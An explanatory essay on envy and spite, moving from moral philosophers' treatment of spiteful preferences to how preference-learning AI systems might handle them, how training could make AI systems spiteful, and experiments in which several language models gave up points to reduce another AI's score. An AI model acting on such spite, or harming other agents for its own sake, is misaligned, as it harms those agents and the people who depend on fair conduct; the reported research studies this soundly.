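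"Double counting" is not quite the right name for this, since each of the 10 admirers counts only once. Excluding external preferences also removes many that seem worth counting. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, describes a woman, Jean, who strongly wants certain graves to be well tended and weakly wants some suntan oil. If a friend could satisfy either wish with equal ease, most people would say the friend should tend the graves. Dworkin was concerned with political decisions rather than favours between friends, so the example does not refute him, but it makes it harder to believe that external preferences have no moral weight in themselves.

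Dworkin's rule would remove both inequality terms from the Fehr–Schmidt formula and leave only x, the person's own payoff. Harsanyi's rule would remove the envy term but could keep b, the weight that leads richer people to give money away. Even Harsanyi's rule would remove too much, because a, the weight on envy, also includes anger at unfair treatment when measured in experiments.

### Who sets the filter

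Dworkin relied on individual rights, rather than on officials inspecting people's motives, to block the decisions that external preferences are likely to produce. He thought it futile to tell legislators to ignore such preferences, since citizens would vote on them anyway. The political philosopher Robert Goodin thinks rights protect people too late. A right can stop a majority from humiliating a minority, but officials who weighed the wish to humiliate have already shown the minority disrespect. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin therefore proposes to "launder" preferences before anyone adds them up.

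He tries to do this without abandoning utilitarianism, by finding reasons in people's own preferences to ignore some of those preferences. For example, many people wish they were not envious, so an official who ignores their envy is doing what they would want on reflection. This argument doesn't work for people who don't regret their envy, such as someone who thinks the rich deserve to be hated.

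People might also agree to give up their hostile wishes if everyone else does the same. But nobody envies the poorest person in a society, so that person gains little from a ban on envy. Goodin sees a similar gap in his argument, since a majority may never need forbearance from a small minority and will then protect that minority only out of moral principle.

He argues that a sadist finds kicking a man more satisfying than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. Therefore, he says, the sadist has an unspoken interest in public policy that upholds human dignity, and officials serve that interest by ignoring the sadist's demands. The argument does not apply to envy, because someone who wants a neighbour's money to disappear does not need anyone to respect the neighbour.

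Goodin expects voters to do much of the filtering themselves. People find it hard to defend purely selfish demands in public, and one vote so rarely decides an election that they give up almost nothing by voting on principle. He cites observers of Thai village meetings, who found that villagers often didn't vote on public works the way they had said they would, because their concern for the community grew during the discussion.

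Unfortunately, the same arithmetic makes spiteful voting cheap. If a reform is worth £1,000 to a voter, and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, voting against it out of spite costs the voter a tenth of a penny on average. Goodin notes that, for this reason, people may behave more fanatically in politics than in private life, and that voters would not filter out their own "principled malevolence".

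Goodin leaves the rest to policy-makers, whom voters can remove afterwards if they disapprove. This check works best when people are later grateful that officials ignored their wishes, and an envious majority may never be grateful. Policy-makers also have their own interests. A government that wants to avoid taxing its supporters could dismiss every demand for redistribution as envy, and Goodin's scheme has no independent body to correct it. His most concrete proposal is much more modest. Parliaments could forbid members to insult groups of citizens in debate, as they already forbid members to insult one another, but members could still vote as they liked.

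### Making some people worse off and nobody better off

A wish that the rich have less might also reflect a correct judgement. If inequality is bad in itself, there is some reason to reduce it even when the poor gain nothing, whether or not the person who says so is envious.

Derek Parfit examined this idea in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*. Parfit (1995) calls people "Telic Egalitarians" if they think it is in itself bad for some to be worse off than others. Suppose half of a population has a well-being level of 100 and the other half 200, and a disaster then brings the better-off half down to 100. Nobody has gained and half have lost a great deal, but the inequality has gone, so Telic Egalitarians must accept that the disaster was in one way a change for the better. Many people find this absurd. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection and thinks it has great force but is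 not decisive.

Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they need not welcome the disaster overall. Those Parfit calls moderate think that a gain that makes nobody worse off always outweighs the inequality it brings. They could still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the second average is higher. Strong egalitarians think that inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when nobody is worse off. Parfit (2012) later argued that moderates don't escape the objection, because a moral theory can reach acceptable overall verdicts and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

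Temkin thinks a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which half are, because it is unfair that some people are blind through no fault of their own. He would not blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He accepts a conclusion that others find absurd, that levelling down can be better in one respect even when it leaves everyone worse off, including the poorest.

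Temkin argues that the levelling-down objection gets its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. His main counterexample is an afterlife in which the worst sinners fare better than the saints. Making the sinners worse off would help nobody, but many people think there is something bad about their faring so well.

If Temkin is right, the Slogan is false as a general rule, but inequality need not be one of the exceptions. Someone who believes that people should get what they deserve could still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Parfit also thinks the Levelling Down Objection does not depend on the Slogan and is more convincing than it. Temkin and Parfit seem to disagree mainly about whether the all-blind world has anything in its favour, and neither has an argument that would persuade someone with the opposite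 intuition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have often accused egalitarians of acting from envy. One of Parfit's examples separates concern for equality from envy. Two populations live on opposite sides of an ocean, and neither knows that the other exists. Their levels of well-being could be 100 and 200, or both could be 140. Nobody can envy people they have never heard of, so anyone who thinks the equal world is better because it is equal has a reason other than envy.

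Someone can also favour the equal world without valuing equality. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. This would be so even if nobody else were better off. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. The Priority View therefore gives no reason to level down.

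How much extra weight the worse off should get is a matter of judgement. If we add up the logarithms of people's levels, the unequal world (100 and 200) is slightly better than the equal one (140 each), because 100 × 200 is 20,000 and 140 × 140 is 19,600. If we give the worse off even more weight by adding up −1/level, the equal world is better, with a total of −0.0143 against −0.0150. By either measure, a gain to the richest that leaves nobody worse off is still an improvement, though a small one.

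### Rawls on excusable envy

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls separates envy from resentment. Envy is hostility towards people who have more, even though this takes nothing away from us. Resentment is a moral feeling, a response to unjust institutions or someone's wrongful conduct. People who feel resentment must therefore be ready to explain what is unjust, and others can check whether they are right. Rawls's distinction therefore handles the case of the unpaid worker better than Harsanyi's list does.

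Rawls also thinks envy is excusable when inequality damages people's self-respect so badly that it would be unreasonable to expect them not to feel it. He thinks this is most likely when people lack confidence in their own worth, when daily life gives them humiliating reminders of the gap, and when they see no constructive way to improve their position. Excusable envy is still not a moral complaint, but the loss of self-respect is a real harm.

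Rawls's principles of justice are those that people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He stipulates that these people are not envious, and they accept inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off group. He considers envy only later, when he asks whether a society with those principles would produce so much excusable envy that it became unstable, in which case we should reconsider the principles. This question matters because the principles set no fixed limit on how far ahead the richest can get.

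Rawls expected a just society to keep envy in check. *The envy and the justice in the well-ordered society* (Santana, 2023) reports that the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought him naive to believe that solving the problem of justice would also solve the problem of envy. A fair society could make envy more painful, since people who do badly in it cannot blame the rules.

### Nozick on self-esteem

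Robert Nozick developed a similar worry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defines envious people as those who, if they cannot have something, would rather the other person did not have it either. *Rawls, Nozick and Gore Vidal on envy*, a blog post, retells a Russian joke about such a person, a poor peasant in despair because his neighbour has bought a cow, who tells God to shoot the cow when asked what he wants done.

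However, a ranking is not enough to identify a motive. T. R. Edward makes this point against Nozick's similar definition of jealousy. He imagines a woman, Clarissa, who wants herself and her friend to have the same triangle on their foreheads. She ranks the outcomes as a jealous person would, but only because she likes triangles and likes people to match. Someone who just likes people to be alike could also fit Nozick's definition of envy.

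Nozick thinks envy arises because people judge themselves by comparison with others. In an isolated village, a man who makes 15 basketball shots out of 150 thinks he is very good, because nobody else there makes more than one. Then a professional player arrives. The villager has lost only his reason for pride, and learning that the professional had earned all his skill would not make him feel better.

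Nozick doubts that equal incomes would reduce envy. People would compare themselves on the remaining differences, such as looks or skill with words. With fewer things to compare, fewer people would find something they were good at. Econlib's *Envy* adds that most of these differences cannot be equalised. Nozick prefers a society with many kinds of achievement and no agreed ranking of them.

Nozick's psychological prediction could be wrong. Money may matter more to self-esteem than a good jump shot does, because it buys housing, health care and influence. The experiments on earned and unearned gaps give his prediction mixed support at best, since people on average destroy less of others' money when it was earned fairly.

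### A vote against making everyone richer

Suppose each of a town's 1,000 residents has 100 units of money. A reform would give 990 of them 110 and the other ten 10,000. One of the 990 votes against it. These philosophers would all let the person vote, but they disagree about how much moral weight the objection has.

| Author | Gives the objection weight if | Gives it no weight if |
|---|---|---|
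| Harsanyi | The voter expects a real loss, such as less freedom | The motive is envy or malice |
| Dworkin | It concerns the voter's own life | It concerns what the ten will get |
| Goodin | The voter would stand by the motive on reflection and could defend it in public | The voter would rather not have the motive, or it is ill will |
| Parfit, on the Priority View | Someone would be worse off in ways that money does not measure | Everyone really would be better off |
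| Temkin | The ten do not deserve their advantage | They deserve it |
| Rawls | The reform is unjust, or would badly damage people's self-respect | It is ordinary envy |
| Nozick | The reform violates somebody's rights | The ten get rich through voluntary exchange |

Harsanyi and Goodin need to know the most about the voter's motives, while Temkin and Nozick care about how the ten got their money and need to know almost nothing about those motives. Temkin and Nozick would still often disagree, since Nozick thinks people can be entitled to money they do not deserve. Temkin might support the reform in the end, because unfairness is only one of the things he weighs.

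Rawls's answer depends on which other reforms are possible. If another version would give the 990 people 150 each and the ten 6,000 each, the town's total wealth would be almost the same and the worst-off would gain five times as much. A voter who rejected the first version because this alternative was possible would have a complaint about justice, even though the first version makes everyone richer.

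To help identify the motive, we could ask whether the voter would still object if the ten lived in a country nobody in the town had heard of. A Telic Egalitarian would, but an envious person would have no reason to. To test for a concern with fairness, we could ask whether the voter can name an unfair rule and would drop the objection if somebody changed it. To tell envy from spite, we could again ask about a gain for someone poorer.

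Many voters will have more than one motive. Suppose this voter values the extra money at +10, feels envy worth −6, and has a reasonable fear, worth −7, that the ten will use their wealth to control the town. The sum is −3, so the voter votes no, and the ballot records only that vote. If we exclude the envy, as Harsanyi and Dworkin would, the sum becomes +3, and we would have to count someone who voted against the reform as a supporter of it.

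## What a value-learning system could do with spiteful preferences

An AI system that acts on what people want will encounter wishes like the voter's, which mix self-interest, envy and fear. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them mainly from human behaviour.

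Russell does not expect such machines to become spiteful by studying spiteful people, just as criminologists don't become criminals by studying crime. If a machine saw an official taking bribes to pay for the children's university fees, it would learn that the official wants educated children, and it would look for a way to help that harms nobody. It could do this because the official has no interest in the harm itself. Russell accepts that a different approach may be needed for people who actively want others to suffer.

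### How envy and pride act like malice

Russell imagines a robot that serves two people, Alice and Bob, by maximising the sum of their utilities. Write w for a person's own wellbeing, meaning things like safety, warmth and food. Alice's utility is then

U = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob) − E × [w(Bob) − w(Alice)] + P × [w(Alice) − w(Bob)]

C measures how much she cares about Bob, E measures her envy, and P measures what Russell calls pride, the pleasure of being better off than Bob. Collecting the terms gives

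U = (1 + E + P) × w(Alice) + (C − E − P) × w(Bob)

Suppose C is 0.2, E is 0.3 and P is 0.2. Alice's utility is then 1.5 times her own wellbeing minus 0.3 times Bob's. Dividing by the first weight (1.5), as with the Fehr–Schmidt formula, gives the utility of a spiteful person with a spite weight of 0.2. Alice cares about Bob a little, but she behaves exactly like someone who simply wants him worse off.

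The match comes partly from the formula, which Russell calls somewhat oversimplified. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's, his envy term has no "max", so it becomes a pleasure as soon as Alice is ahead, and only the sum of E and P affects what she does. Russell also notes that people usually envy visible things, such as status and possessions, rather than wellbeing. Alice may envy Bob's car without seeing how hard he worked for it. A robot could sometimes reduce that kind of envy without taking anything from Bob, for example by telling Alice about the work.

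If the robot counts every preference, Alice benefits from her envy. When Bob cares only about himself, the robot gives Alice's wellbeing a weight of 1.5 and Bob's a weight of 0.7 (his own 1 minus her 0.3), so it gives her anything that would benefit either of them equally. Without her envy and pride, the weights would be 1 for her and 1.2 for him, and Bob would get it. Her envy alone would not make the robot destroy Bob's things, because his wellbeing still has a positive weight. But with four neighbours like Alice, Bob's weight would be 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, and the robot would make him worse off even if nobody else gained anything material.

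For sadism and malice, Russell follows Harsanyi and would let designers ignore the preference, which he describes as putting a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". He considers doing the same with envy and pride but sees several difficulties. Envy and pride are very common, and they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in milder forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. They also make it hard to tell how much people care about each other. If Alice's caring for Bob (C) is 0.6 and her envy and pride (E and P) add up to 0.5, her utility is 1.5 times her own wellbeing plus 0.1 times Bob's. She makes the same choices as someone who has no envy or pride and cares very little about Bob, with a C of about 0.07. A robot that wanted to ignore her envy and pride but keep her kindness would have to know whether to use 0.6 or 0.07, and her choices between her own wellbeing and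 Bob's fit both.

Russell illustrates how common such preferences are with the economist Jeffrey Sachs's story of a Bangladeshi farmer who lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, but said he was happy because his neighbour had lost even more. Money-burning experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that most people do not want others to lose when nobody has provoked them.

### One request, two motives

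Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to help stop a neighbour getting a council grant for home repairs. In one case, the neighbour qualifies for the grant and the person asking simply can't bear them to have it. In the other, the neighbour has lied about their income, so a poorer family will miss out. The table compares five approaches a designer could take.

| Approach | Request made from spite | Request made as a fair complaint |
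|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | Helps only if the satisfaction of everyone who wants the neighbour to lose outweighs the neighbour's loss | Also counts the poorer family's gain, so is more likely to help |
| Give no weight to wishes that others have less | Refuses | Ignores the wish, but may still act for the poorer family |
| Filter by motive | Refuses if it detects the spite | Helps if it believes the person |
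| Use what people would want on reflection | Refuses if the spite would fade | Helps if the person would still object |
| Follow agreed norms for assistants | Helps with an honest objection but not with lies or harassment | Gives the same help |

A rule that ignores every wish for someone to have less also ignores the fair complaint, because the person making it, too, wants the neighbour to lose the grant. But the system can still check the claim that the neighbour lied, or pass it on, without giving the wish any weight. It can then help the poorer family for that family's own sake. The rule does worse when nobody else would gain. If the council would keep the money, the only reasons to act are that lying is wrong and that it may encourage others to lie. A system that adds up people's wellbeing could easily miss the first reason and underestimate the second.

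Filtering by motive is closest to how people judge one another, but it works only if the system can recognise the motive. It also gives spiteful people a reason to disguise their requests as complaints.

### What people would want on reflection

A system could instead estimate whether the person would still have the wish if they understood it better. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an extremely advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever the resulting wishes agree.

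Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Someone who could look into Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up this reason as an excuse. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to stop hating people one day. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, has a milder example. A person campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, but would change their mind if they could see how bitter they felt towards people who wear them.

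Both examples depend on the person disapproving of their own hostility. Someone who approves of their hatred may keep it however long they reflect, which is also a problem for Goodin's proposal to launder preferences. The method could also strengthen a grudge, for example if the person learned that the neighbour had cheated before.

Requiring people's wishes to agree provides some further protection, because few people are likely to share a wish to hurt one particular neighbour. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen. This makes it harder to get the AI to do something terrible, but spiteful wishes are often wishes to prevent something, such as a neighbour getting a grant. In the same essay, he changed his mind about building these rules in from the start, because they could make a bad first design too hard to change.

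A few malicious people could do far more damage if the system settled disagreements by bargaining. Arbital describes a version in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if people fail to agree. Suppose that 99 percent of people would use this power to create a good future, worth 1 to everyone, while 1 percent would create a hell, worth −100 to everyone else. Failing to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to an ordinary person, who would therefore prefer even an empty future, worth 0. The malicious 1 percent could demand nearly everything in return for not creating the hell.

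In a 2023 addition, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it is reason enough not to bargain from that starting point. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* sets out the objection and proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to them. In the grant example, the neighbour would have some say in whether the AI adopts other people's wishes about the neighbour. This would protect an honest neighbour from spite, but it could also protect a dishonest one from a fair complaint, depending on how much influence counts as "meaningful".

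Arbital also suggests a fallback in case most people turn out to be selfish even on reflection. The people who built the system would get a single yes-or-no vote on the result, based on their own extrapolated wishes. If they rejected it, the system would start again and leave out any part of people's decision-making that would, given unchecked power, act without caring about others. That would remove sadism but might not remove envy, because an envious person with unchecked power would no longer be behind anyone and might treat everyone else quite well.

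### Agreed norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists antisocial preferences among the known problems for systems that try to satisfy human preferences. It argues that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards.

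They do not discuss a request like the one about the grant, but a plausible standard would be that an assistant helps people make honest objections through official channels and refuses to help with lies or harassment. The assistant would not need to know the person's motive. It would help a spiteful person write an honest letter, but if the neighbour qualifies, that letter will contain little that could stop the grant.

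Honest reports can still do serious harm when the rules are petty or the penalties harsh. Someone could truthfully report a neighbour whose fence is five centimetres too high and cost them thousands of pounds. A developer could set a norm for such cases by considering everyone who is likely to send the same request. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who ask for help with an objection have a fair complaint and the other 20 are spiteful. If helping someone with a fair complaint does 5 units of good and helping a spiteful person does 10 units of harm, helping everyone does 80 × 5 − 20 × 10, or 200, units of good overall. If the request is for a record of when the neighbour leaves the house, the good might be 1 and the harm 100, and helping everyone would do 1,920 units of harm overall. A person who openly says that they want the neighbour to suffer has shown that they are in the spiteful group,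 so the assistant can refuse a request that it would normally accept.

People can also agree on norms motivated by envy. The Bolivian dairy farmers who protested against a bonus for richer milk were in effect enforcing a norm that nobody should earn a higher price. A negotiation that included the farmers who would have earned the bonus might have ended differently, though they could still have given in to a large enough majority.

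### Finding out why someone asked

People's choices often cannot reveal their motives, because many combinations of preferences and mistakes lead to the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an extreme example from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that even a learner that favours simpler explanations can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Designers of value-learning systems therefore have to build in assumptions about which motives and mistakes are likely.

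Most systems that learn preferences assume that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes. In the most common version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose β is 1 and objecting to the grant has a utility 2 higher than staying silent, both for a spiteful person and for someone with a fair complaint. Each will object with a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent. Because both are equally likely to object, a system that starts with a one in five estimate that the person is spiteful will have the same estimate after seeing the objection.

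A follow-up question can help distinguish spite from a fair complaint. The assistant could ask, "If the council confirmed that your neighbour qualifies, would you still want to stop the grant?" Suppose that 80 percent of spiteful people would say yes, along with 10 percent of those with a fair complaint, perhaps because they distrust the council. A yes then raises the probability of spite from 20 to 67 percent. But if spiteful people learn what the question is for and only 20 percent of them say yes, a yes raises the probability only to 33 percent.

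Responses to offers are harder to fake than answers to questions because the person has to give something up. The assistant might find another source of money for the poorer family, so that the neighbour's grant no longer leaves the family worse off. That would satisfy someone who was worried about the family, but not someone who objects to lying. The assistant might also help the person get the same grant, which should satisfy an envious person but not a spiteful one. If the complaint is about the lie, the council could quietly correct the record and take the money back. A person who also wants the neighbour publicly humiliated wants more than a fair result, though the motive could be punishment rather than spite.

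Another approach is to ask people to choose a rule before they know whom it will affect. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses experiments to examine why people refuse offers in the ultimatum game. Participants decide for both roles before they know which one they will have, so someone who chooses a refusal threshold can't be acting on a grudge against a particular proposer. An assistant could similarly ask what the council should do about false claims in general. If the person would forgive a friend for the same lie, the complaint is probably about the neighbour. But a spiteful person can sincerely support a fair rule and still enjoy applying it to someone they dislike.

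Some people will also be wrong about their own motives, as Fred was. Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2019 review by Jackson and co-authors which suggests that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they decide how to take revenge. They may sincerely say they want to prevent further wrongdoing and still choose a punishment that doesn't prevent it. Russell suggests replacing revenge with a policy aimed at deterrence and prevention, which weighs the harm of punishing someone against the benefits to society. A system could follow this policy without working out the motive, since it would reject a punishment that deters nobody, whoever asked for it.

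### How AI systems could become spiteful themselves

An AI system could also become spiteful itself and try to frustrate people or other AI systems without being asked. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts a desire for vengeance and hostility to particular groups as spite, as long as the system wants the harm for its own sake. It discusses spite's value as a commitment device in bargaining and describes several ways training could produce spite.

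Competition is one possible source of spite in AI systems. Suppose two AI agents each have 10 points, and one can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the other's. If developers keep agents with high scores, they will favour those that leave the other agent alone and finish with 10. If they keep only the agent with the higher score, they will favour one that attacks and wins by 9 to 5. Over many rounds of this selection, agents could come to value the other side's losses for their own sake. Developers could avoid this by judging each agent on its own score and by replacing games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

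Training might also fail to discourage cruelty that agents never act on during training. Agents may learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since no agent betrays another during training, none carries out the punishment, and the results don't show that it is too harsh. The harshness would appear only later, when another agent made a mistake.

A system could also infer spite from human behaviour. Companies train language models partly on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Suppose that nine in ten raters prefer a kind answer to a cruel one by 2 units, while one in ten prefer the cruel answer by the same amount. Under the choice formula above, raters choose the kind answer in about 80 percent of comparisons, and a system that treats them all as one person will infer that people prefer it by about 1.4 units. The minority reduces the inferred preference for kindness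 but does not reverse it. It would have more influence if its members rated most of the answers about a group they disliked.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite, but a filter has the same problem as the assistant with the grant request. A rater who prefers an answer that recommends punishing a cheat may want revenge or may want fewer people to cheat. The Center accepts that AI systems should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour and that researchers need better ways to tell justified punishment from spite. It also warns that a system known to be less spiteful could get worse deals from hostile rivals, but expects this effect to be small.

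Spite can be both a useful commitment device and something a system wants for its own sake, because a training process can favour a motive for its results even if the system never considers those results. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy. A serious objection to the argument about competition is that competition between agents had played little part in the training of language models when the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote its report in 2023. That argument therefore applies mainly to systems that learn by playing against one another, while the argument about human feedback applies to language models directly.

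### How language models behave in these games

Most tests of language models have used the ultimatum game, and the models have generally been less willing than people to refuse low offers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), all of the four models tested except DeepSeek would accept less money than human responders. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer. It also estimates that Gemma has an envy weight of about 0.45 and a weight of about 0.54 on being ahead, which reverses the usual human pattern. But this envy weight is inconsistent with accepting any positive offer, because in the Fehr–Schmidt formula a responder with a weight of 0.45 should refuse any offer below 24 percent of the money, while one that accepts everything has a weight of about zero.

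The results also change with the instructions. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), 300 pairs of language-model agents with profiles based on survey data about real people played the ultimatum game for ten rounds. Refusals peaked at 19 percent in the seventh round, then fell to about 2 percent by the last, even though the average offer had dropped from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. A steady dislike of being behind would have produced more refusals as the offers got worse. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused more offers when researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust, as people do in similar experiments. The paper suggests that the models may be reproducing well-known findings from their training data. If so, ultimatum games reveal more about the models' training data than about their preferences.

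Other tests let models punish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model gives 50 points to a partner who gives nothing back, and can then remove 30 of the partner's points by giving up 1 of its own for every 5 removed. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model sees someone divide 30 points with a third party and can give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper's title describes the finding as models putting "emotion over cost". Both designs measure punishment rather than spite, because the target may have behaved badly. To test for spite, researchers could keep the same rules for removing points but give the model a partner who had been generous.

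*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of envy. Eight models chose between options that gave points to the model and to another AI. In one game, the best option for both gave the model 5 points and the other AI 7. The next best gave them 4 and 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the 4 and 2 option every time, giving up 1 point so that the other AI got 5 fewer. This is the same trade as in the opening example of two people with 10 and 20.

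By the earlier formulas, this choice requires a spite weight above 0.2 or an envy weight above 0.5. But the models had another reason to make it, since the instructions described an evaluation scored out of 100 points. Claude's explanation called a small lead "reasonable in a competitive evaluation". A model that treats the highest score as the winning one may choose the lead to succeed at the task, just as a chess program takes its opponent's pieces to win. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe another model, Mistral Small, as consistently cooperative, although it also reliably chose the 4 and 2 option and justified it as fair. Calling that option fair is strange, since the first option would have given both sides more.

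Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour is harder to explain as a wish for a modest lead. In a different game, the options gave the model and the other AI, respectively, 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. Llama moved from moderate options to ones that imposed large losses on the other AI, even when this reduced its own score. Moving from 4 and 1 to 2 and −2 means giving up 2 points to take 3 from an AI that is already behind. Envy of the other AI's points in that round can't explain this, and simple spite explains it only if the weight on the other AI's losses is above two thirds. However, the researchers had told the models whether they were ahead or behind overall and what the other AI had chosen, so Llama's choices may have been attempts to catch up or retaliate. The same explanations could apply to a Qwen model that gave up four points to reduce the other AI's score after an aggressive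 move.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy. Gemini 2.0 Flash described being outperformed by "a lesser model" as "infuriating". The researchers acknowledge that models may report emotions they do not have. The questions also encouraged such answers by asking models to imagine a more successful rival and rate their feelings. The models' choices about points are better evidence, but the eight models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

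A few changes to the points game would separate spite from an attempt to win. The researchers could tell the model that nobody will compare the scores and that the other AI cannot respond, then let it choose either 5 points each or 4 for itself and none for the other AI. Choosing the second option would be much closer to spite, because the model would be giving up a point to leave the other AI with nothing when it had no contest to win, no inequality to reduce and nothing to avenge.
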